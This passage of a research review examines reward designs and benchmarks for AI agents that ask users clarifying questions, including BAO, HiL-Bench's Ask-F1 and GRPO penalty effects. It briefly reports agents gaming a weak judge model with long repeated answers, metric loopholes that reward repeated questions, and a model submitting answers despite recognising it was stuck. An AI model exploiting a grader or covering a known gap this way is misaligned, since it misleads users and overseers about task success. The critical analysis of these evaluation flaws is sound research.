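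Sun and colleagues argue that the effort term also improves success, because an agent without it asks many poor questions instead of asking about what is blocking it. The localization results only partly support this. Removing the effort term alone lowered F1 by about 3 points, but removing both it and the preference term gave the highest F1. The BrowseComp-Plus results fit the argument better, but the differences are only 1 to 4 points on 100 test questions and could be due to chance.

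The effort and preference terms also conflict. On localization, proactivity was 87.15 without the preference term and 75.55 with it. One reason may be that one user wants at least three rounds of questions, and the agent can run out of questions that the original report answers.

The effort term raised proactivity by 37.8 points on localization but by only 2.9 on the research questions in BrowseComp-Plus, where more than half of the sessions still failed the low-effort test. This may be because a bug report shows more clearly what the user knows. In research, the agent has to distinguish facts about what the user wants from facts it should look up itself.

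### A score that resembles the reward

The proactivity score measures nearly the same thing that the effort term rewards. A session passes if all its questions are low-effort, which is also the condition for the bonus. GPT-5-Nano assigned the grades in both training and the main test. Sun and colleagues point out that the score doesn't use the values 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, but it does use the same grades. A high score therefore mainly shows that the agent learned to ask questions that the grader rates as low-effort. Whether it also saved the user effort depends on how well the grades reflect real effort.

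This also makes the comparison with GPT-5 uneven, because only the PPP agent was trained on the grading rules. GPT-5's low score may partly reflect wrong answers given without asking, which the score counts as high-effort.

The personalization score leaves out sessions in which the agent asks no questions, so an agent gets no credit for correctly asking none when the user doesn't want any.

### How the agent's questions changed

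On vague prompts, the share of sessions in which the agent asked at least one question rose from 50% to 100% on localization and from 51% to 85% on BrowseComp-Plus. The share stayed low on precise prompts. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to recognize ambiguity and to ask only when necessary.

However, this test has the same weakness as the detection test in *Ambig-SWE*, because the agent could tell vague prompts from precise ones by length alone. A better test would use long, detailed requests that omit one essential fact. A rate of 100% also suggests that the agent asks whenever a prompt is vague, without first checking whether the project's code clarifies it.

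On localization, the average number of questions per session rose from 0.5 to 1.2 during training, and most of the increase came from low-effort questions. Medium-effort questions became more common at first and then declined, while high-effort ones remained rare. Without the effort term, medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing.

The rise and fall may result from how GRPO compares rollouts. Early in training, the agent asks questions in some rollouts of a group and not in others. If the rollouts with questions succeed more often, the update favours asking, and a penalty of 0.1 is small beside the difference between success and failure. Later, the agent asks in nearly all rollouts and succeeds more often. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group succeed, four with one medium-effort question and four with none. The penalty alone then determines the update. The clipped rewards are 0.9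 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are −1 and +1, as large as in a group split evenly between success and failure.

Sun and colleagues chose the size of the penalties and bonuses by trial and error. In preliminary experiments, they counted the questions per session and the share that were good.

| Reward for questions | Questions | Good questions | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
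| No penalties or bonuses | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51.4% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 89.6% |
| Penalties and bonuses | 1.10 | 1.02 | 92.7% |

The penalties eliminated most of the poor questions but also more than half of the good ones. The remaining good questions may have been enough, since the full reward hardly reduced F1 in the main experiment. Adding the bonuses brought back some good questions. This fits the effect of clipping if localization often earns partial credit in training, because a bonus still raises the reward when the task score is below 1.

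### Other simulators and new preferences

An agent trained with one simulated user could learn patterns specific to that simulator, so Sun and colleagues tested the trained localization agent with four other models simulating the user.

| Simulated user | Personalization | Proactivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano (used in training) | 89.26 | 75.55 | 56.26 |
| GPT-4o | 92.12 | 74.85 | 54.66 |
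| GPT-4.1 | 95.88 | 86.90 | 56.65 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 83.73 | 85.55 | 56.66 |
| GPT-5 | 83.25 | 89.45 | 58.06 |

Sun and colleagues describe the variation as small, which is true of F1. The agent could get useful answers from all five models. But proactivity varied by almost 15 points and personalization by almost 13, although the agent hadn't changed. The simulated user both answers the questions and grades them, so some of this variation may come from stricter or more lenient grading. A difference of a few points between two agents means little unless the same model played the user for both. All five models come from OpenAI and follow the same grading instructions, so comparing them can't reveal a fault in those instructions.

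The eight new preferences test whether the agent learned to follow instructions about questions or just memorized the 12 in training. Its average score on them rose steadily during training. Without the preference term, the average rose at first but began to fall after about 100 steps. The score for asking questions in JSON fell from about 1.00 to about 0.30. The model could evidently produce JSON from the start, so the preference term helped at least partly by preserving an ability that training on the other terms would have damaged.

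All eight new preferences concern the wording or format of a question. The preferences about whether, when and how often to ask were all used in training, so the test doesn't show whether the agent could follow a new rule about timing, such as a request to save all its questions for the end of the day.

### From finding functions to repairing bugs

Sun and colleagues also tested the localization agent on the full task of repairing the code, using the first 100 issues of SWE-bench Verified. With vague prompts, its success rate rose from 0.29 before training to about 0.36 after, and its average number of questions rose from 0.10 to 1.8. Medium- and high-effort questions again increased and then declined, so the habits the agent learned while finding functions carried over to a longer task it hadn't practised.

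The gain in success is less certain, because a rise of seven points on 100 issues is about as large as the uncertainty in the comparison. The rise also closes only about a quarter of the gap to 0.558, the untrained model's result with precise prompts. Finding the right function is only part of a repair, and the agent was not trained to write or test a patch.

With precise prompts, the success rate fell from 0.558 to about 0.530. A drop this small could be due to chance. If it is real, training on localization may have weakened the agent's ability to edit code, or training mostly on vague prompts may have made it slightly worse at working from complete ones. An experiment that trained on full repairs, with a larger share of precise prompts, could help tell these explanations apart.

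## Why a flat penalty on questions can fail

A flat penalty takes the same amount off the reward for every question, however easy or useful the question is. Let $R(\tau)$ be the task reward for a rollout $\tau$, $U(\tau)$ the number of actions that involve the user, and $w$ the price of one such action. Training then maximizes the average of

$$R(\tau) - w\,U(\tau)$$

In theory, a designer can use $w$ to choose how much the agent asks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks without asking, 60% with one question, 70% with two and 72% with three. It does best by asking three questions when the penalty per question is 0.01, two when it is 0.05, one when it is 0.15, and none when it is 0.3. Plotting success against the number of questions gives a *Pareto frontier*, a curve along which the agent can't succeed more often without asking more. A better training method raises the whole curve, so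 the agent succeeds more often with the same number of questions.

Yao and colleagues tried three values of the penalty $w$ in their work on Behavioral Agentic Optimization (BAO), a training method presented at ICML 2026. They measured success with *Pass@U-k*, the share of tasks the agent solves when it may take at most $k$ user-involving actions per rollout. Raising $w$ reduced user involvement but also hurt task performance. Some loss is expected, since a higher penalty trades performance for less user involvement, but no value of $w$ improved that trade-off. They attribute this to sparse rewards, which give the agent too little guidance on how to gather information, and they set $w$ to zero.

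### What counts as involving the user

The tasks come from *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a set of training environments with simulated users. The agent can take three kinds of action. "Action" usually sends the user a question, "Search" retrieves information, and "Answer" submits a solution for checking.

In their experiments, Yao and colleagues count only "Answer" as involving the user. (One sentence in their appendix lists "Action" instead, apparently by mistake.) A clarifying question therefore carries no penalty, but asking the user to check an answer does. This rule makes sense in Function-Gym, where the agent works out a hidden formula by requesting its output for chosen inputs, because a program supplies those outputs. It makes less sense in Telepathy-Gym, where the agent asks yes-or-no questions to guess what the user is thinking of, or in Turtle-Gym, where it uses such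 questions to find the hidden twist in a short story. A language model answers those questions, and Qian and colleagues describe them as direct communication with the user.

The choice affects the *user involvement rate*, which is the share of the agent's actions that involve the user. An agent that asks 14 yes-or-no questions and submits one answer has a rate of 7%. An agent that asks two questions and submits one answer has a rate of 33%, although it bothers the user far less. The BAO experiments therefore show how to stop an agent from submitting repeated guesses, but they provide little evidence about how a penalty on clarifying questions would work.

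### Examples first, then narrower penalties

BAO begins with supervised training on example conversations, which Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o write to show particular habits. In these conversations, the agent keeps a short list of possible explanations in memory and narrows it with each reply. It revises its hypothesis after a failed answer. It also plans, choosing questions that rule out whole classes of explanation and tracking its remaining turns.

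In one Turtle-Gym story, a person cleans up piles of excrement at a company every day and is highly respected. The agent lists several explanations, rules some out by asking questions, and then uses a turn to ask whether the phrase is a pun about programming. The person turns out to be a programmer who cleans up old, messy code.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows, with two penalties. The first subtracts $\lambda_{\text{ans}}$ when the agent submits two answers in a row without gathering information in between. BAO therefore still charges for some user involvement, even with $w$ at zero. The second applies when the agent fails after only $T'$ of its $T$ turns, typically because it has used up its token allowance on long reasoning. Each turn then loses

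$$\lambda_{\text{think}}\,\frac{T - T'}{T'}$$

Under a flat penalty, a failed rollout earns more when it involves the user less. The second penalty has the opposite effect, because a failed rollout loses less if the agent kept interacting. For example, with $\lambda_{\text{think}} = 0.01$, an agent that fails after 5 of 15 turns loses 0.02 per turn, or 0.1 in total.

### Results

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They compared BAO with the best training settings from *UserRL*, using equal numbers of examples. The table gives percentages for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column is the user involvement rate. "Any answer" means the agent could keep submitting answers until its turns ran out.

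| Task | Training | First answer right | One of first two right | Any answer right | User involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function-Gym | UserRL | 24.4 | 41.0 | 52.6 | 37.6 |
| Function-Gym | BAO | 26.9 | 53.5 | 69.2 | 21.5 |
| Function-Gym | BAO without the habits | 24.4 | 37.2 | 47.4 | 24.8 |
| Function-Gym | BAO without the penalties | 33.3 | 46.2 | 71.8 | 37.6 |
| Telepathy-Gym | UserRL | 48.8 | 51.2 | 65.9 | 42.5 |
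| Telepathy-Gym | BAO | 51.2 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Telepathy-Gym | BAO without the habits | 48.8 | 53.7 | 56.1 | 14.5 |
| Telepathy-Gym | BAO without the penalties | 39.0 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 52.9 |

BAO clearly reduced repeated guessing. Its advantage over UserRL on the first answer is much less certain, because it amounts to two of the 78 test tasks in Function-Gym and one of the 41 in Telepathy-Gym. The smaller model gained much more in Telepathy-Gym, where its first answer was right 56.1% of the time with BAO and 26.8% with UserRL.

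In Function-Gym, BAO's examples raised final success from 47.4% to 69.2%, while its penalties cut user involvement from 37.6% to 21.5% and left final success almost unchanged. In another test there, examples of memory and revision helped most when the agent could submit many answers, while examples of planning improved its first answer.

Turtle-Gym remained hard, with scores of 11.3% for BAO and 5.9% for UserRL. In training, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, played the user and judged the answers. Some agents learned to confuse it with long, repeated answers. When GPT-4o replaced it for testing, the UserRL agent kept 15% of its training reward and the BAO agent kept 58%. A limit on repeated answers can therefore also make a weak judge harder to exploit.

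UserRL doesn't penalize involving the user, so these results show only that BAO beats training without a penalty. The evidence against a flat penalty comes from the separate test with three weights.

### How failed attempts can discourage asking

A flat penalty might also fail because of how GRPO compares rollouts. To illustrate with an example that is not from the BAO experiments, suppose an agent attempts a hard task four times and fails each time, after asking zero, one, two and three questions. Each question carries a penalty of 0.1.

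| Questions | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.34 |
| 1 | −0.1 | +0.45 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.45 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is −0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.112. Without a penalty, all four rewards would be 0 and the group would produce no update. With the penalty, the update strongly reinforces not asking questions, even though no rollout succeeded. As the agent stops asking, its average reward rises from −0.15 to 0, so the training curve improves while the success rate stays at zero.

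A smaller penalty doesn't solve this. At 0.001 per question, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels $w$. Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, but it matters only when the penalties are about as tiny. The same cancellation may explain why BAO worked about equally well across a tenfold range of $\lambda_{\text{ans}}$. Even with $\lambda_{\text{ans}}$ at 0.0005, user involvement in Function-Gym was 24.2%, compared with 37.6% when Yao and colleagues removed both penalties.

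A single success in the group changes this result. If the rollout with two questions had succeeded, its reward would have been 0.8 and its advantage +1.67, while the rollout with no questions would have had an advantage of −0.24. The damage therefore depends on how often every rollout in a group fails. An agent with a 5% chance of success per rollout fails all eight in about 66% of its groups, but an agent with a 30% chance does so in only about 6%.

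Discouraging questions is reasonable if they can't help. Early in training, though, the agent may fail because it hasn't yet learned to use the replies. The model that Sun and colleagues started with gained nothing from being able to ask before training, but gained a good deal afterward. A flat penalty at that early stage could stop the agent from asking before it learns to use the answers. Once no rollout contains a question, comparing rollouts within a group can't reveal that asking would have helped.

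### The same problem with refusals and long answers

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed a similar collapse in models that may decline to answer, in *Abstention as an Action*. The reward is 1 for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one, and 0 for declining. They prove that when answers become so rare that a group of $G$ rollouts contains at most one, that answer's advantage is $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, regardless of $\lambda$.

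The same arithmetic applies when questions are rare. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight asks, and the other seven fail without asking. For any penalty $w$ between 0 and 1, the asking rollout receives an advantage of +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails. Asking then becomes more common only if it leads to success more than half the time. Yet asking raises the expected reward whenever its chance of success exceeds $w$, which is 10% if $w = 0.1$. With no penalty, a rollout that asked and failed would receive an advantage of 0, so the failure would not discourage asking.

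Che and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and within ten updates it stopped answering questions that it could demonstrably still solve. Training of this kind often includes a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues show that this term weakens as the model gets closer to never answering. Their proof assumes that answering every question loses points on average. The equivalent for asking would be an agent whose questions initially lose more points than they gain.

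A penalty on response length is closer to the flat-penalty objective, since it is $R - wU$ with tokens in place of questions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a small model on mathematics with GRPO and subtracted up to 0.3 from every reward in proportion to the length of the response. At first the penalty removed waste. After 400 steps, the model used 41% fewer tokens and its accuracy had fallen only from 88.8% to 86.8%. The penalty then removed reasoning that the model needed, and by step 1,200 the model used 90% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 68.0%.

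### Three possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to penalize questions only in successful rollouts. The four failures in the example would then each receive a reward of 0 and produce no update. But the agent would also receive no penalty for interrupting a user repeatedly and then failing.

Lee and colleagues tested this idea by giving correct answers a bonus for brevity, without adjusting the reward for wrong answers. One run kept an accuracy of 84.4% with 59% fewer tokens, but a second run with a different random seed collapsed to 59.6%. Adding a length term for wrong answers, even with a weight of 0.01, also led to collapse. They attribute this collapse to constant pressure to shorten wrong answers, but the formula they print penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, so the cause is uncertain.

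A designer could also start with no penalty and raise it gradually, which gives the agent time to learn to use replies. In their final method, Lee and colleagues increase the weight on brevity by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cut it by 5% when accuracy drops by more than 2 points. The model reached 88.4% accuracy with 62% fewer tokens. These results can't be attributed to the schedule alone, because the method also rewards only correct answers and adjusts its target length.

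Increasing the penalty gradually would not alone fix groups in which every rollout fails, because even the first tiny penalty would have its full effect there. It would also require either penalizing questions only in successful rollouts or using a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With that version, the advantages in the worked example would be between −0.15 and +0.15 and would shrink with the penalty. Che and colleagues find that this version preserves the intended size of a penalty but still collapses in their setting, though more slowly.

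The third remedy is a fixed budget, which lets the agent ask a few questions without penalty and then no more. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) allows up to three questions per rollout. Failed rollouts with zero to three questions would then receive the same reward, so the budget doesn't encourage silence. But it gives the agent no reason to hold back a question, and it sets the same limit for a task with no missing details as for one with five.

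Li and colleagues add a reward that depends on whether the request is ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking at least once about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for asking about a clear one. It also loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous request. On questions about financial tables, their 7-billion-parameter model asked in 87% of the ambiguous cases and 26% of the clear ones. Without this reward, the rates were 17% and 4%, even though questions weren't penalized. After supervised training alone, the model never asked, so a flat penalty would have had very few questions to penalize. The method needs each training request to be labeled as ambiguous or clear, and ordinary user requests don't have such labels.

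### Why graded penalties may have worked

The penalties that Sun and colleagues used are larger than some that caused trouble in these examples, yet their agent came to ask more often. Several differences could explain this:

- Their main coding task gives partial credit for finding some of the right functions, so fewer groups should end with identical task scores. Function-Gym gives only 0 or 1.
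- They started with a 36-billion-parameter model that already asked in about half of the sessions with vague prompts, and they describe no supervised stage. The BAO models were much smaller, and Qian and colleagues found that models of 4 and 8 billion parameters needed supervised examples before reinforcement learning worked well.
- They charge for questions that the user can't easily answer and leave easy ones free, while Yao and colleagues count submitted answers.
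- They clip rewards at zero, which would remove the pressure towards silence in the worked example if the software clips before it compares the rollouts.

Neither group compared a flat penalty with a graded one on the same task, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters most. A model can also keep asking some questions despite a penalty. Li and colleagues cite results for SGP, a self-play method with an adjustable penalty coefficient, whose model asked about 43% of ambiguous requests and 21% of clear ones.

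## Scoring whether the agent asks about the right gaps

Li and colleagues labeled whole requests as ambiguous or clear, so their model could earn the bonus for asking even if it asked about the wrong thing. Scoring the questions requires a list of what each task leaves out. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) wrote such lists for 300 tasks in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Half are coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are from BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent answers plain-English questions by writing SQL database queries.

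Each task has three to five *blockers*, which are gaps that the agent can't close by exploring and has to ask about.

| Type of blocker | Share | Coding example | Database example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | The instructions don't give the value a parser should return when it fails | The user wants a count of "quick pit stops" but doesn't say how quick |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | The code must handle part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean removing it or rewriting it | The user asks about "countries in the Middle East", and people draw that region differently |
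| Contradictory information | 22% | One requirement gives administrators a special privilege and another source denies it | The user asks about schools in northern California but names southern ones |

Human annotators wrote the blockers, and other people reviewed each task in five or six rounds. Every blocker has one exact answer, which appears nowhere in the code, the database or the instructions. The answer must be hard to guess. For example, a missing port number doesn't qualify if the answer is 8080, because many programs use that port by default. The answer to one blocker must not reveal the answer to another.

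Each task also had to pass two automatic checks. Without the ask tool, the models used for checking could solve it at most 5% of the time. With every answer supplied, at least one model's success rate had to approach 90%. (Scale AI's leaderboard page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gives the second limit as 85%.) The first check excludes tasks like the `InheritDocstrings` bug in *Ambig-SWE*, which a capable agent could probably fix without asking. But because the checks keep only tasks with a large gap between the two conditions, the size of that gap doesn't measure how much missing details lower success on real requests.

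### One stored answer per question

The agent asks its questions through a tool called `ask_human`. The tool uses the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B to compare each question with descriptions of the task's blockers and with example questions about them. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns that blocker's stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Because Llama doesn't write the replies, it can't give away extra details, as some of the simulated users described earlier could.

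A real person would often be more helpful, and might respond to a vague question by asking which part the agent means. The agent can't tell from the reply "irrelevant question" whether its question was too broad or about something unimportant. It gets the same reply if it asks about a real ambiguity that the annotators missed.

Llama also makes mistakes. On questions that people had labeled, its acceptances were right 97% of the time (precision), but it accepted only 91% of the valid questions (recall). If those errors are independent, an agent that asks one valid question about each of four blockers will get all four answers only 69% of the time, and will otherwise have to rephrase. Elfeki and colleagues say they aimed for high precision because rejecting valid questions would undermine the benchmark, but that is a reason to aim for high recall.

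### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

*Question precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker. *Blocker recall* is the share of the task's blockers that the agent resolves by asking. If $Q$ is the set of questions, $Q_{\text{rel}}$ the relevant ones, $B$ the set of blockers and $B_{\text{addr}}$ the resolved ones, then

$$P = \frac{|Q_{\text{rel}}|}{|Q|}, \qquad R = \frac{|B_{\text{addr}}|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

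Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. Suppose a task has five blockers and the agent resolves four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. The ordinary average would be a respectable 44%, but Ask-F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.08}{0.8 + 0.08} \approx 14.5\%$$

When each relevant question resolves a different blocker, Ask-F1 simplifies to $2h/(n+k)$ for an agent that asks $n$ questions and resolves $h$ of $k$ blockers, which gives 8/55 in this example. Another question therefore raises the expected score when its chance of resolving a new blocker is greater than half the current Ask-F1.

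Ask-F1 doesn't account for the value of the task or the burden of interrupting the user, so maximising it is different from asking whenever a question is worth the interruption. Suppose an agent has resolved three of four blockers with three questions, for a score of 6/7, or 86%. A fourth question raises the expected Ask-F1 only if it has more than a 43% chance of finding the last blocker. But the task will fail without that answer, so a user who wants working code might accept a question with a 20% chance.

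### Three cases that strain the metric

If an agent resolves all four blockers with four questions and then asks whether it should also update the changelog, its Ask-F1 score falls from 100% to 89%, even though the user can answer the extra question in a second. Skipping one of the four necessary questions instead would have lowered the score to 86%. Ask-F1 therefore penalizes a harmless extra question almost as much as an omission that makes the task fail.

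Another problem arises when one question covers two blockers. Suppose the user wants a list of "overcrowded" schools with a good overall rating. The agent doesn't know what counts as overcrowded or which of several rating columns to use, and it asks about both in one message. By the formula alone, this should score 100%, because one relevant question addressed both blockers. But the tool matches each question to at most one blocker and returns only that answer, so the agent scores 67%. To earn full marks, it has to ask again, interrupting the user twice for what a person could have answered in one reply. If it had asked more generally how to interpret the request, the tool would probably have classified the question as irrelevant and the score would have been zero.

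Every HiL-Bench task has at least one blocker, so the benchmark can't distinguish an agent that always assumes something is missing from one that can recognize a complete request. Ask-F1 is undefined for a task with no blockers, because recall would be zero divided by zero. Precision is also undefined if the agent correctly asks nothing. The benchmark could still include such tasks by pooling questions across all tasks, so that needless questions would lower precision and staying silent would not.

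The printed formula has another loophole, because it counts repeated questions about the same blocker as relevant. An agent could therefore make up for bad questions by repeating a good one. The models tested don't seem to have done this. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, asked an average of 4.5 questions per database task, of which 54.3%, or about 2.4, were relevant. It also resolved an average of 2.4 blockers per task.

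### Gaps that appear only during the work

In *Ambig-SWE*, an agent could tell from the first prompt that details were missing, but most HiL-Bench blockers become apparent only after the agent has started work. For example, a request for schools with a high overall rating looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. This design is meant to stop the agent from asking all its questions at the start.

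Elfeki and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks with the ask tool but without access to the database or the accompanying business rules. Its recall fell from 61% (63% in one version of the paper) to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictory requests, since the agent can often see both conflicting statements in the prompt.

The result shows that the agent must explore to ask well on these tasks, but not why. It may not notice a gap until it sees the database, or it may suspect one but be unable to phrase a precise question. Without the column names, it could ask only what "overall rating" means, and the tool might reject that as too broad. Some of the lost recall may therefore come from the tool's strictness. The test used only one model and only the database tasks.

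### Scores with full information and with the tool

The figures below come from the main results table in the version of Elfeki and colleagues' paper on Scale AI's website. In that table, Claude Opus 4.6 has the best scores, 39.3% on database tasks and 9.4% on coding tasks. The paper's text and the main results table in the other version give 38% and 12% instead. The 39.3% and 9.4% scores match the full leaderboard in both versions and the 24% that the summary chart shows for both kinds of task together. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds.

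| Model | Solved with full information | Solved with the ask tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | |
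| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

According to Scale AI, the agents were told in the prompt that a knowledgeable person was available and that they should ask about anything they couldn't resolve themselves. The two GPT models still averaged fewer than two questions per task. Gemini averaged 6.6 per database task, but many of its questions were too broad.

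Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the agents lack judgment about when to ask, since they can do the work when they have all the information. The drop in solved tasks exaggerates the problem somewhat, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to succeed. If an agent resolves each of four blockers independently with a probability of 61%, it gets all four in only 14% of runs, and in at least one of three runs 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39.3%. The estimate doesn't fit GPT-5.4, which solved far more database tasks than its recall of 22.7% would predict, so either its good questions were concentrated in a few tasks or it guessed some of the answers.

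On the coding tasks, Ask-F1 ranks the models differently from the number of tasks they solved. Claude has the lowest Ask-F1 but solved the most tasks, about 14 of 150, compared with two for GPT-5.4. Claude asked 4.7 questions per task and resolved 1.2 blockers, while GPT-5.4 asked 1.8 and resolved just under one. Whether Claude's approach is worse depends on how much the extra questions bother the user, but Ask-F1 fixes that trade-off in advance.

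All four models scored lower on coding than on databases. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that coding models have learned so many common conventions that they fill a gap with a plausible default without detecting it. Databases have more terms specific to one organization, which makes gaps easier to detect.

### How the models failed

Elfeki and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs, and the ask tool made little difference because these models rarely detected missing information. Gemini often stalled on database tasks without the ask tool. With it, Gemini went on to write a query but often used the wrong tables or columns.

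The finding about Claude needs more caution. The blog post *HiL-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude recognized it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment" failures, those in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. The failure tables show that this was nine of 20 cases, all from database runs without the ask tool, where Claude couldn't have asked anyone. With the tool, it was eight of 20. These eight are better evidence that noticing a gap doesn't always lead to a question, but they are too few to give a reliable rate.

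### Newer models

Elfeki and colleagues later added more models to the full leaderboard. The table shows three of them alongside two of the original four.

| Model | Coding tasks solved | Coding Ask-F1 | Database tasks solved | Database Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 36% | 17% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 48% | 27% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 30% | 39% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 31% | 39% | 51% |
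| Kimi K2.6 | 0% | 22% | 29% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 made by far the largest advance. Its recall on coding tasks was 55%, about twice that of GPT-5.4, and it solved 32% of them. The paper's statement that no model exceeds 50% recall on coding is therefore out of date. One release can raise scores this much, so the scores of the first four models shouldn't be taken as a limit on what agents can do. The makers of those four models have since released newer models than any in this table.

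The other differences are less clear. Across both domains, GPT-5.5 solved 29% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27%, a gap within the margins of error of about 5 percentage points that Scale AI gives for scores in this range. On database tasks, Opus 4.7 solved as many as Opus 4.6 despite a lower Ask-F1, and GPT-5.5 solved fewer than both despite a higher Ask-F1. An agent also has to use the answers correctly, which Ask-F1 doesn't measure.

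### Turning the metric into a reward

Ask-F1 gives one number at the end of a task, which makes it a sparse training signal. Elfeki and colleagues therefore trained on a simpler reward with two parts. Each question earns 0.3 if it targets a blocker and loses 0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a resolved one. At the end, the agent also receives the share of blockers it found:

$$R = 0.3\,h - 0.1\,m + \frac{h}{k}$$

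Here $h$ is the number of blockers found, $m$ the number of irrelevant or repeated questions and $k$ the number of blockers in the task. The next table shows both measures for a task with four blockers.

| What the agent asks | Ask-F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Two relevant questions | 67% | 1.1 |
| Four relevant questions | 100% | 2.2 |
| Four relevant and four irrelevant | 67% | 1.8 |
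| Four relevant and 12 irrelevant | 40% | 1.0 |

The second and fourth agents have the same Ask-F1, but the fourth earns a much higher reward because it found every blocker. In this task, finding a blocker adds 0.55 to the reward in total, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new one is above about 15%. The reward penalizes extra questions less than Ask-F1 does, which is sensible when every blocker is essential.

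The final part of the reward is zero if the agent finds no blockers. Elfeki and colleagues describe this rule as a safeguard against agents that avoid asking, but the share of blockers found is already zero in that case. The rule makes a difference only in tasks without blockers, where it prevents division by zero.

The reward has no term for completing the task, so an agent that found every blocker and then wrote no code would earn the maximum. The experiment is unusual among those described so far because any improvement in solved tasks has to come indirectly from better questions.

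### What the trained model learned

Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B separately on 120 tasks from each domain. They tested each version on 30 other tasks from the same domain and on tasks from the other domain. The scores come from a chart in their paper. The chart doesn't explicitly label which of the two cross-domain scores belongs to which domain, so the cross-domain column relies on their order.

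| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before training | Ask-F1 after training on the same domain | Ask-F1 after training on the other domain | Solved before | Solved after training on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 46% | 30% | 11% | 24% |
| Coding | 4% | 21% | 12% | 1% | 7% |

Both precision and recall improved within each domain. Training on the other domain gave a bit less than half of the same gain in Ask-F1. The model also solved more tasks, so it must have used at least some of the answers. With 30 test tasks, though, the improvement is equivalent to about four extra database tasks and two extra coding tasks. (One percent of 30 is less than a whole task, so the percentages are probably averages over repeated runs.)

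Elfeki and colleagues conclude from the transfer between domains that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, and didn't just learn habits specific to databases or code. The transfer at least makes it unlikely that the model only learned to ask about column names, because that wouldn't have helped it on coding tasks.

But several other habits would transfer just as well. Every task in both domains contains at least three blockers, so a model could improve by learning that there is always something to ask about. An untrained model with an Ask-F1 of 4% was asking very little or almost nothing relevant, so it had plenty of room to improve this way. The model could also have learned to ask narrow questions about one value at a time, because the same Llama model judges relevance in both domains and rejects broad questions. The blockers may share other patterns too, since teams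 following the same rules wrote them all.

Testing the model on complete tasks would separate these explanations, because a model that can detect gaps should ask few questions when nothing is missing, while one that has learned to expect gaps would keep asking. It would also be useful to compare the model with one that earns the same reward for any question in the right format. Without such tests, the experiment shows only that better asking transfers between two parts of one benchmark, not that the model can detect gaps in general.

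### Agents that see the problem and keep trying

Missing information often produces no error. A query for "quick pit stops" will run with whatever cutoff the agent chooses for "quick", so the agent may never learn that it chose the wrong one. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied obstacles that are harder to overlook. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and left the instructions intact but broke the environment, for example by making the source folder read-only.

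The ImpasseBench benchmark has 12 such conditions. Six are persistent barriers that only outside help can remove, so an agent that always keeps trying will fail on them. Three prevent the agent from testing its repair but still let it write one. Two are temporary faults that disappear if the agent tries again, and it will fail on these if it gives up at the first error. In the last condition, the reported bug doesn't exist.

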